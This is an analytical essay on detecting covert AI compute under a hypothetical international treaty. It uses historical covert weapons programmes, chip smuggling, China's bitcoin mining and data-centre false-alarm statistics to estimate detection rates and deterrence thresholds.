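| Estimate | What it refers to | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100% above 10 megawatts, none of four below | Data centers that Clymer's program recognized in images, as Koopmanschap and Barten report | Test on a sample |
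| 78% and 15% | Frontier chips that Epoch AI has traced to an owner and to a building | Public records |
| 98.5% | Existing chips that the American and Chinese governments could track down, according to the AI Futures Project | Judgment and modeling |
| 0.1 to 1.4% | Share of the world's AI computing power that China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence | Judgment and modeling |
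| Over 70% | Chance that espionage would uncover a covert project | One commenter's opinion |

*AI 2040*'s supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong post *Additional research for Plan A*, gives an 80 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent for the share of computing power China could divert without being clearly exposed. Such an interval normally leaves a 10 percent chance on each side, so the forecasters would see a 10 percent chance that China could divert more than 1.4 percent without clear exposure. If exposure depends mainly on the amount diverted, this implies that a government that diverted 1.4 percent would have about a 90 percent chance of being clearly exposed, and one that diverted 0.1 percent would have about a 10 percent chance.

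The scenario has 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so the range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. On this reading, a competent government could divert 200,000 of them with a 90 percent chance of leaving no clear evidence. That is twenty times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think an unconcealed site is mostly detectable, so the forecasters evidently expect concealment to make detection much harder.

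These chances cover only the diversion of the chips, before the agreement takes effect. Monitors would then have years to find the cluster. One of the scenario's authors wrote in an online discussion that the team was very confident that no project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain undiscovered by 2040, mainly because they expected reliable lie detectors and better verification tools by then. The team was less sure that existing technology would be enough, though detection still seemed very likely.

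The commenter who put the chance of discovery by espionage above 70 percent was describing a world that had dismantled its advanced chip industry, where governments would presumably take the search very seriously. The comment gives no reasoning for the number and no time limit, which matters because the same chance implies very different detection rates over different periods. A 70 percent chance of discovery over the fourteen years that the hidden project takes in *AI 2040* corresponds to a detection rate of about 0.09 per year, while the same chance over three years corresponds to 0.4 per year. At the lower rate, if others had to find a project within eighteen months, they would have only a 12 percent chance of doing so.

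## How long earlier hidden programmes stayed hidden

No treaty limits AI computing yet, so there are no past violations to study. But governments have hidden other large projects from their treaty partners, and the time it took others to discover those projects gives a rough estimate of the detection rate h.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states. In four of them (Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran), IAEA inspectors failed to notice secret facilities. The inspectors mainly checked nuclear material at declared sites, so they did little to look for undeclared ones. The Soviet biological weapons programme, a fifth case, violated a 1972 treaty that had no inspections.

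| Hidden project | Start | Discovery | Delay | How outsiders got proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | Inspections after the Gulf War, with help from a defector |
| Libya's centrifuges | 1995 | 2003 | 8 years | Spies inside the supplier's network, then a seized shipment |
| Syria's reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Photographs from inside the building, obtained by Israel |
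| Iran's Natanz enrichment plant | 2000 | 2002 | 2 years | Announcement by an exiled opposition group |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1989 | 14 years | A defecting scientist |

The starting years are approximate. The Soviet programme is older than 1975, but that is when the treaty took effect.

In Iraq, Western agencies were watching for centrifuge parts and missed a second effort that used electromagnetic separators, a method the United States had largely given up after the Second World War. In Syria, American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. In 1979, an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and the United States suspected a weapons accident. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued about the cause for a decade, until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute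 in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain and described the programme's scale.

Human sources contributed to all five discoveries, and routine inspections produced none of them. This fits the conclusion of *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA today finds suspicious locations mainly through tips from national intelligence services, which appear to be irreplaceable.

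But people don't leak often. Biopreparat, the organization that ran much of the Soviet programme, employed roughly 30,000 people. If only 3,000 of them knew the work's purpose, one decisive defection in fourteen years is one per 42,000 person-years. That is about forty times rarer than the yearly chance of one in a thousand per person used earlier to illustrate whistleblowing. At that rate, a project with 500 insiders would have about a 1 percent chance of exposure per year. Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad, so this defection rate may be unusually low.

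### A yearly rate from the delays

If the detection rate is constant, the natural estimate is the number of discoveries divided by the total time the projects stayed hidden:

h = 5 / (9 + 8 + 6 + 2 + 14) = 5 / 39 ≈ 0.13 per year.

At this rate, outsiders have a 12 percent chance of finding a project in any one year and a 40 percent chance of finding it within four years. In the earlier example, where a government stands to gain four times what it could lose and outsiders have four years to search, deterrence requires a rate of 0.4, three times as high.

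With only five cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.04 to 0.26. The rate also depends on which dates are used. Iran began its secret centrifuge work in 1985, long before it built Natanz. Counting from then gives a delay of 17 years instead of 2 and lowers the rate to 0.09. British and American intelligence suspected Libya by 2000, and the United States openly questioned Soviet compliance in 1980. Counting suspicion as discovery raises the rate to 0.19. A range of 0.1 to 0.2 is about as precise as these cases allow.

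Nuclear weapons projects were slow, so even slow detection often came in time. As far as is publicly known, no country has acquired a nuclear weapon while belonging to the treaty; North Korea left first. This was partly luck. Inspectors got into Iraq's secret sites because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, and nobody knows how much longer the programme would otherwise have stayed hidden. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had been making biological weapons for years when Pasechnik defected, so that discovery came too late to count towards the detection probability p.

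### Cases missing from the list

The calculation omits programmes that nobody ever discovered, so the estimated discovery rate is too high. If two more countries had each hidden a programme for twenty years without being found, the total would be five discoveries in 79 years, or 0.06 per year.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* gives two reasons to think there are few such secrets. A country that wants nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige has to let others know that it has them, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Israel and South Africa are partial exceptions, since neither was quick to announce its weapons. The first reason is less convincing for AI, because a government could use a secret model to design weapons or plan operations without telling anyone that the model exists.

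The list is also biased the other way, because the best-known cases are those that surprised people. Western governments exposed Iran's second enrichment plant, at Fordow, in 2009, only about three years after work on it began. Programmes that foreign pressure stopped at an early stage attract even less attention. If the list omits five projects that outsiders each found within a year, the corrected total is ten discoveries in 44 years, or 0.23 per year.

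Monitoring has improved since most of these projects began. After Iraq's secret programme was discovered, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors access to nearly any location in a country. More than half of the treaty's non-nuclear members have adopted it, and no country is known to have built or run a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while its protocol was in force. That could mean the protocol deters cheating, few countries wanted to cheat, or inspectors missed something. With no known attempts, we can't calculate a detection rate.

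### How accurate intelligence estimates have been

Researchers have also compared intelligence agencies' predictions with what countries later did. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American estimates of nuclear programmes, found that they overestimated some countries' progress and underestimated others'. Miller (2021) reached a more favourable result after examining close to 200 American assessments of foreign nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Nearly 80 percent of those that could be tested were correct.

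The 80 percent figure includes correct "no" answers as well as correct "yes" answers, and most countries never try to build a bomb, so it is not a detection probability. If ten out of 100 countries had a secret programme, an analyst who always answered "no" would be right 90 percent of the time and find none of the ten.

Miller found that the assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, and attributes the improvement to analysts learning from early failures. If agencies tracking AI projects have to learn in the same way, cheating would be easiest in the first years of an agreement.

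Intelligence agencies may know a country's capabilities well and still fail to warn of a nuclear test. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina. In 1969, British intelligence promised its government six months' warning of an Indian nuclear test in the atmosphere and more for a full-scale underground one, but said India could prepare a simple demonstration at short notice. Indian scientists resumed work on a device in 1972 and exploded it in May 1974. The British had written five months earlier that India was well placed to do this, but they gave no warning of the test itself. The test did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had not joined. A government watching a rival's stock of AI chips could similarly know what the rival was able to do and get no warning before it acted.

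The same article finds that the agencies habitually exaggerated only where they expected an arms race. An AI agreement between rivals would probably create that expectation.

### Smuggled AI chips

The closest existing example of hidden AI hardware is the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, which US export controls have restricted since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

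Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which document almost 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody noticed, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds chips that bypass dealers. This gave about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two, with more weight on the one based on documented cases.

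The documented total depends heavily on two cases. Servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro account for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, for another 111,000. The Megaspeed figure comes from comparing records. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of these went to China.

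On December 8, 2026, American prosecutors linked the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. They had charged Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang in March over the Supermicro servers, and now added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. Prosecutors allege that the group diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Courts have not yet tested these allegations. Epoch AI had treated the cases as separate, with different suppliers, so it may have counted some chips twice. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also in the Supermicro figure, the documented total would fall from about 280,000 to 170,000.

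The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the conspirators allegedly used replica servers to pass American inspections after shipping the real ones to China. Inspectors under an AI agreement would therefore have to confirm that the chips they count are genuine.

Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect 25 percent of smuggling as a central estimate, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. Chips smuggled evenly over 2024 and 2025 would have been in China for about a year on average by the end of 2025. If a quarter of them had been detected by then, the yearly detection rate h satisfies 1 − exp(−h) = 0.25, so h is about 0.29. The range of 10 to 80 percent corresponds to yearly rates between 0.1 and 1.6.

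This agrees loosely with the weapons cases but adds little support, because the 25 percent is an assumption, based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected. Smuggling is also easier to detect in some ways than a government hiding its own chips. Dealers have to attract customers, which a government does not, and this exposes them to reporters. Catching one repeat offender can also reveal years of earlier shipments. In other ways smuggling is harder to detect, because smugglers do not face treaty inspectors and selling the chips is legal once they are inside China. Exposing a smuggler also may not reveal where the chips are running, which inspectors looking for a hidden cluster need to know.

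### Bitcoin mining in China after the ban

China banned bitcoin mining in 2021. The ban is rare evidence of what happens when a government with strong control over its territory prohibits a form of large-scale computing. Miners run specialized computers that compete to solve puzzles, and the network pays the winners in bitcoin. The computers' combined speed is called the *hashrate*.

China's ban on Bitcoin mining seemed to work completely only at first. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that the worldwide hashrate fell by 38 percent in June 2021, roughly China's share at the time. China's measured share was zero in July and August, then jumped to 22 percent in a single month.

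| Date | China's share | How it was measured |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Miners' apparent locations |
| July–August 2021 | 0% | Miners' apparent locations |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Miners' apparent locations |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Miners' apparent locations |
| October 2025 | 14% | Locations, equipment sales and software use |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | Locations, equipment sales and software use |

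The early figures come from mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings and whose internet connections suggest where they are. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) describes it as unlikely that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites within a month. More likely, many had kept operating, or soon restarted, while their connections appeared to come from other countries. The figure of zero was therefore probably wrong, and an inspector who relied on the pool data that summer would have reported full compliance.

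Hashrate Index, which produced the two most recent figures, combines pool data with equipment sales and software use, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Sales are a useful check because miners cannot disguise them by rerouting their internet connections. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024, according to a Reuters investigation relayed in Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025). The data firm CryptoQuant estimated China's share of global Bitcoin mining in late 2025 at 15 to 20 percent, somewhat higher than Hashrate Index's figures.

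China's mining has grown since the ban even though its share of the network has fallen, because the whole network has grown faster. China's hashrate was about 40 quintillion guesses per second in January 2022. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, puts it at about 115 quintillion in mid-2026, down 8 percent in a year, partly because of enforcement in Xinjiang. If the machines use about 20 joules per trillion guesses, which is plausible for fairly modern equipment, they draw about 2.3 gigawatts, enough to run about 1.4 million H100s and their cooling.

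An AI cluster of that size would be harder for China to overlook than the mining, because the miners work at many scattered sites, some of them off the grid, and a large training run is much harder to split up. Some officials may also know about the mining and tolerate it. A source at an equipment maker told Reuters that cash-strapped local governments had built too many data centers and had electricity and computing power to spare. An AI agreement could run into the same problem if a national government signs it in good faith but provincial officials profit from ignoring violations.

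Outsiders can estimate the total amount of cryptocurrency mining without knowing where most of the machines are, but only because miners have to submit their work to a public network to get paid. A hidden AI cluster would have no reason to send its results to anyone.

### How AI projects differ from the earlier cases

Power use should make a large AI cluster easier to find than a secret enrichment plant. Centrifuges that can make enough uranium for one bomb a year need less than a megawatt, while 10,000 H100s need about 16 megawatts with cooling. Satellites have also improved much since Iraq and the Soviet Union began their programmes. Therefore, the detection rate for clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents or more is probably above the historical 0.13, though these cases cannot show by how much.

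On the other hand, nuclear work leaves physical traces. IAEA inspectors took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found particles of man-made uranium that Iran struggled to explain. Computing leaves no similar traces, so once a government has removed the chips, inspectors may find only an empty building with an unusually powerful cooling system. A hidden cluster could also resemble any of thousands of commercial data centers, whereas few innocent facilities resemble an enrichment plant.

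An AI project may also have far fewer insiders than the Soviet programme did, and it may be much faster. The five weapons projects stayed hidden for almost eight years on average. If an AI project takes eighteen months and others need a year to respond, they have to find it within the first six months. A detection rate of 0.13 per year gives them only a 6 percent chance of doing so.

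## False alarms among thousands of commercial data centers

Inspectors can find more hidden clusters by flagging more buildings as suspicious, but most of those buildings will be innocent. Suppose a country has 5,000 commercial data centers and one of them hides a banned cluster. The inspectors' test, perhaps based on heat and electricity use, flags a hidden cluster 90 percent of the time. Its *false alarm rate*, the share of innocent sites it flags, is 2 percent.

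With a 2 percent false-alarm rate, inspectors should expect about 100 false alarms from the 4,999 innocent sites and 0.9 correct ones. The chance that a given flag is right is therefore 0.9/100.9, or just under 1 percent. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. The error rate at any one site is low, but there are so many innocent sites that nearly all flags are false.

A flag is therefore very weak evidence against a particular data center, but it still helps inspectors choose where to look. If they visit every flagged site, about 100 in all, and each visit always reveals whether the cluster is there, they have a 90 percent chance of finding it. Visiting the same number of randomly chosen sites would give them a 2 percent chance.

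### Adding a second test

A second test of the same quality would clear all but two of the 100 innocent sites flagged by the first, if the two tests' errors are independent. The chance that a site flagged by both tests is the hidden cluster rises to about 29 percent. But the chance that both tests flag the hidden cluster is only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent.

Before any test, the odds that a given site is the hidden cluster are 1 to 4,999. A hidden cluster is 45 times as likely as an innocent site to test positive (90 percent against 2 percent), so each positive result multiplies the odds by 45. After two positive results the odds are 2,025 to 4,999, and after three they are about 18 to 1.

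| Inspectors act on a site if it trips | Chance of catching the cluster | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first test | 90% | 100 | 0.9% |
| Either of two tests | 99% | 198 | 0.5% |
| Both of two tests | 81% | 2 | 29% |
| All of three tests | 73% | fewer than 1 | 95% |

If visits are cheap, inspectors should visit any data center that tests positive on either test. A government needs stronger evidence, closer to that in the last row, before accusing another of breaking a treaty.

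These figures assume that the tests raise false alarms for different reasons. A bitcoin mine runs hot and draws constant power, so it could trip both a heat test and an electricity test. If half of the innocent sites that trip the first test also trip the second, 50 remain flagged, and the chance that a site flagged by both tests is guilty falls from 29 percent to less than 2 percent.

The example also assumes that a hidden cluster exists. If the country has only a one-in-ten chance of having one, a site flagged by both tests has about a 4 percent chance of being a hidden cluster. When the agreement deters more cheating, a larger share of its alarms are false because there are fewer hidden clusters to find.

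Nuclear inspectors accept a higher false alarm rate than 2 percent. Cogswell and Huber (2021), in *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors*, describe 90 percent detection with 5 percent false alarms as normal safeguards practice, and design a detector for submarine reactors to that standard. At that rate, a fleet of ten submarines would produce on average one false alarm in every two rounds of measurement, while 5,000 data centers would produce 250 in every round. Nobody has published a comparable rate for hidden AI clusters, and the tests of Clymer's satellite image program described earlier do not provide one.

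### How many data centers there are

The number of innocent sites depends on how small a cluster the inspectors are looking for. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated how many data centers exceeded certain sizes, based partly on company reports and the industry's total power consumption. Pilz and Heim gave 70 percent confidence intervals and expected to have missed many sites, especially in China and among smaller companies that run their own data centers.

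More recent counts use different methods. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) merged more than 27,000 pieces of public evidence into one inventory in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*. Data Center Map's *Data Centers* is a commercial directory where operators advertise, and 451 Research sells a database that includes cryptocurrency mines.

Other counts cover only the larger or more AI-focused sites. Synergy Research Group's *U.S. Hyperscale Investment Shifts Decisively Inland* (2026) covers the sites of 21 large cloud and internet companies. ABI Research's *Number of Neocloud-Operated Data Centers* (2026) covers neoclouds, newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips. Neocloud sites probably resemble a hidden cluster more than any others. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026) lists only sites its researchers have verified.

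| What the count covers | Number worldwide | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 megawatts, 2023 | 10,000–30,000 | Pilz and Heim |
| Above 10 megawatts, 2023 | 335–1,325 | Pilz and Heim |
| Above 100 megawatts, 2023 | 110–225 | Pilz and Heim |
| All sites in a public-evidence inventory, 2026 | 9,946 | Xie and colleagues |
| All sites in a commercial directory | 11,102 | Data Center Map |
| All sites in a commercial database, 2026 | over 13,000 | 451 Research |
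| Sites of 21 large cloud and internet companies, end of 2025 | 1,360 | Synergy Research Group |
| Neocloud sites, 2026 | 696 | ABI Research |
| Verified large AI sites, August 2026 | 75 | Epoch AI |

The pool of sites that could hold a cluster needing at least 10 megawatts may be somewhat larger now than in 2023. The 21 companies in Synergy's count alone have more sites than Pilz and Heim's upper estimate for that size, although some of those sites may be smaller than 10 megawatts. With 1,500 sites in the pool, the 2 percent test produces 30 false alarms, and a flag is correct 3 percent of the time. If inspectors also have to look for clusters as small as 100 H100-equivalents, the pool could plausibly reach 20,000 sites. The test would then produce 400 false alarms, and a flag would be correct 0.2 percent of the time. The test would probably also be less accurate for clusters that small.

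The number of commercial data centers is growing. Synergy knew of 803 more sites that the 21 companies were planning or building. A broader count in Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (July 2026) put the worldwide pipeline of large data centers at almost 1,500. ABI Research expects the number of neocloud sites to more than triple by 2035. An agreement would slow this growth if it stopped chip production, but not if it allowed a rising ceiling.

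Public lists of data centers are least complete for government sites and companies' own data centers, which are the most likely places for a hidden cluster. Data Center Map's *About our Data* says that its directory has limited coverage of both, and that no rule obliges operators to register their sites centrally. Only 37 percent of the directory's entries give the site's power capacity.

### Telling AI sites from other buildings

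Even with good data on a site, analysts often cannot tell whether it runs AI. Xie and colleagues selected 451 candidate sites and searched for evidence specific to each one, such as reports of AI chips or of a building designed for them. They could confirm only 181 and classified the other 270 as unresolved, because a lack of public evidence does not show that a site has no AI. Inspectors would have to assume the same, since a government hiding a cluster would not publicize it.

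To extend their search beyond the confirmed sites, Xie and colleagues trained a model on features such as power capacity, cooling and server density. They judged each of the model's rules by how much more common confirmed AI sites were among the facilities it selected than among all facilities. They use the rules to concentrate the evidence, and do not claim that they can classify any single site with certainty. The test in the opening example is useful in the same way, because it raises the share of guilty sites from 1 in 5,000 among all sites to about 1 in 110 among those it flags.

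Inspectors can also narrow the search by size. Xie and colleagues expect AI-oriented sites to make up 4 percent of data centers in 2030 but 29 percent of their power capacity. Inspectors who start with the sites that use the most electricity will therefore find a much higher proportion of AI sites, though most of those AI sites will be legal.

Many buildings that use as much power are not data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts each, enough for roughly 75,000 H100-equivalents, and the largest reach 500 megawatts. Chip factories, chemical plants and university campuses also run around the clock, as do smelters and paper mills. At one megawatt, the list also includes hotels and telephone exchanges. A 100-kilowatt load would be unremarkable in millions of commercial buildings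 in the United States alone.

A short visit, or an indoor camera that both sides trust, should be enough to rule out most of these look-alikes. A smelter has no rows of servers, and bitcoin mining machines contain specialized chips that cannot train AI models. A legal data center full of AI chips takes longer to clear, because inspectors must check that its operator has declared all of them.

### How wrongful punishment weakens deterrence

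A government has less reason to comply if others might punish it anyway. Let *a* be the chance that a complying government is wrongly punished. Complying is then worth −aL on average, where the formula for the required detection probability p* previously assumed zero. Cheating does no better than complying when

(1 − p)G − pL − K ≤ −aL,

which gives

p* = (G − K + aL) / (G + L).

If the penalty is four times the gain and the project cost is zero, the detection probability needed for deterrence (p*) is 20 percent when there is no wrongful punishment. It rises to 24 percent if the probability of wrongful punishment (a) is 5 percent, and to 60 percent if a is 50 percent.

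| Chance of wrongful punishment, a | Penalty equal to the gain | 4 times the gain | 19 times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 53% | 24% | 10% |
| 20% | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% | 53% |

The risk of wrongful punishment raises p* most when the penalty is heavy. If the penalty is nineteen times the gain from cheating, a 5 percent chance of wrongful punishment nearly doubles p*. When K is zero, p* is an average of 100 percent and a, the chance of wrongful punishment, weighted by the gain and the penalty respectively. A heavier penalty therefore moves p* closer to a but never below it. For example, if a complying government has a 30 percent chance of being punished, no penalty can deter it from cheating unless the chance of detection is above 30 percent.

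The formula assumes that a violator whose project succeeds is safe from all punishment, including wrongful punishment. But a government that has won only a commercial lead may face the same risk of false accusation as an innocent one, which would reduce its gain from cheating. In that case p* becomes (G − K)/(G + (1 − a)L), and a 50 percent chance of wrongful punishment raises p* from 20 to only 33 percent.

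The chance of wrongful punishment, a, applies to the whole country and depends on both the test's false alarm rate at each site and what happens after a site is flagged. Data Center Map lists 4,088 data centers in the United States, and a test with a 2 percent false alarm rate would flag about 82 of them. Suppose inspectors who follow up have a 1 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a flagged site is a violation. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99^82, or 56 percent. If each such error led to the full penalty, p* would rise from 20 to 65 percent in the example. If the chance of error per flagged site were 0.1 percent, a would be 8 percent and p* would be 26 percent.

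A country with many data centers is therefore more likely to be wrongly accused than a country with few, though it may also be the country other governments most want to deter. Careful follow-up protects it more than a moderately more accurate test would. Halving the false alarm rate halves the number of wrongly flagged sites, while a second team reviewing each case independently might remove most of the remaining errors. Inspectors also learn from each visit. A paper mill flagged this year will probably be flagged again next year, but inspectors will already know that it is a paper mill.

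### What it costs to check a flag

A hundred visits a year is well within what international inspectors can manage. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the global ban on those weapons, inspected chemical industry sites in more than 80 countries 4,891 times from 1997 to August 2025, or about 170 times a year, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Scher and colleagues point out that American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty.

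Getting inspectors into a country quickly is harder. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) lists preparations that member states were supposed to have made. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named the airports or other points where inspectors could enter, 20 had given no usable information about visas, and 107 had not told the organization which radio frequencies its teams could use. Losing several weeks to paperwork would be too long a delay if others had only six months to find an AI project.

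A visit can also expose secrets. Baker and colleagues list model weights, algorithms and users' data among the sensitive information in AI data centers. Their criteria for judging a verification method include confidentiality and the rate of false alarms. False alarms make confidentiality harder to protect, because if 99 out of 100 flags are wrong, 99 out of 100 visits put an innocent company's secrets at risk.

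Governments worry about espionage as well as trade secrets. Daley notes that the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector who checked how the cluster's chips are connected and used could learn how fast a country can mobilize computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Records of when chips are busy could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

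Inspectors can limit these risks by narrowing what they examine. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, and suggests that inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring equipment. Daley would require that the inspected side be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

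Cogswell and Huber's submarine detector shows how physical design can protect a secret. It measures particles that a reactor keeps emitting after it shuts down, so inspectors can confirm from outside the hull that the reactor is still there. The signal's strength would also reveal how hard the reactor had been working, and so roughly how far the submarine had traveled. To prevent that, the navy moves the detector closer or further away within an agreed range, without telling the inspectors the exact distance. An equivalent for data centers might confirm that a building holds fewer than a certain number of AI chips without revealing what the chips are doing.

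### The 1963 dispute over inspections

False alarms were also behind the 1963 dispute over a nuclear test ban, in which the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and according to Daley, neither came from a technical expert. Visits that reassured one side gave the other reason to fear spying.

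The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and they never settled on a number. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the one kind that needed intrusive inspection.

Whether the difference between three and seven visits mattered depends on how often a violator would have tested. In the earlier illustration, with one secret test among forty unexplained tremors, inspectors had less than a 20 percent chance of reaching it with either number of visits. If ten of the forty are secret tests, seven random visits have an 89 percent chance of reaching at least one, and three have a 59 percent chance. Under either proposal, a government with a p* of 50 percent would then have been deterred from a series of ten tests but not from a single test.

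A hidden cluster is easier to catch in this respect because it usually stays in one place. Inspectors with forty suspicious buildings on their list could visit all of them in under six years at seven visits a year, or in just over thirteen years at three. Both rates are far too slow for an eighteen-month project, so inspectors would need a shorter list or many more visits a year.

The dispute also showed how opponents of an agreement can use technical doubt. A country might have been able to muffle an underground explosion, but how well depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of the test ban stressed the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating was reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard muffling would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. Daley expects the same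 argument over AI, with the added problem that fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance and strengthens those who demand more access.

Joint testing could narrow such arguments before governments take fixed positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI needs a much faster version, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. Measuring a false alarm rate would be a good early task. If a detection method flagged none of 150 randomly chosen sites that everyone knew to be innocent, the parties could be about 95 percent confident that its false alarm rate was below 2 percent.

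### Challenge inspections that nobody requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member that suspects a violation can demand a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a site in another member's territory. The accused government has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can block the request. Six of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include some form of challenge inspection.

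No member requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 28 years. The OPCW's inspectors still have to be ready for one, so they practice every year. In May 2025, thirteen of them trained in Slovakia with live chemical agents.

Members made no requests even when they distrusted one another. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, but the OPCW could never verify that its declaration was complete. The OPCW later documented many uses of chemical weapons in Syria and attributed some of them to the country's armed forces. Within a week of an attack in the city of Douma in April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions the choice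 of one of the targets.

Members have preferred to ask the OPCW for missions designed for a particular case, which it has carried out in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia and Ukraine, among other countries. The OPCW attributes this preference to the challenge procedure having been designed for a different political environment.

Another likely reason is that a challenge is a public accusation. If a government acts on evidence as strong as the two positive tests in the opening example, it will be wrong about seven times in ten. Each mistake would embarrass it, might reveal what its intelligence services can see, and could provoke a challenge in return. A government that wants to avoid this will wait for near certainty, which may come too late. The chance of timely detection therefore depends on both its satellites and its willingness to act.

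Routine visits avoid much of this difficulty, as the OPCW's thousands of industry inspections suggest. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could automatically visit every site flagged by an agreed test, along with some randomly chosen sites that were not flagged, so that a visit would not imply an accusation. The random visits would also show how many violations the test misses. Challenge inspections would remain for cases that routine visits do not cover, such as a defector's tip about a building on a military base.

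### Choosing which sites to visit

Inspectors who cannot visit every suspicious site should choose partly at random, because a violator who can predict their choices will use one they plan to skip. Deterrence requires a higher chance of a visit at sites that could hold larger clusters, because a violator would gain more from using them.

Suppose a country has ten large sites, where the gain from an undetected violation equals the penalty for a detected one, and a hundred small sites, where the gain is a quarter as large. If a visit always exposes a violation, deterrence requires a 50 percent chance of a visit at each large site and a 20 percent chance at each small one. Inspectors can achieve this with 25 visits, five to large sites and twenty to small ones. If they spread the same 25 visits evenly, every site has a 23 percent chance of a visit, which is slightly more than the small sites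 need but less than half of what the large ones need.

Inspectors must also decide how thoroughly to inspect each place. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) studies an inspector who divides a fixed amount of effort between two parties and may miss violations. The best division depends on the *detection function*, which gives the chance of finding a violation for each amount of effort. If each extra unit of effort raises that chance by less than the one before (a concave function), the inspector should spread the effort over both parties. If each extra unit raises it by more (a convex function), the inspector should choose one party at random and concentrate on it.

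The table shows why, for an inspector with two teams and two countries to cover. The detection probabilities are illustrative.

| Detection function | One team finds a violation | Two teams find it | Chance in each country if spread | Chance in each country if concentrated at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | 50% | 75% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Convex | 10% | 60% | 10% | 30% |

In the convex case, a government with a p* of 25 percent cheats if the teams are spread out. It complies if they work together, because it does not know which country they will visit. This works only if the choice of country stays secret until the teams arrive.

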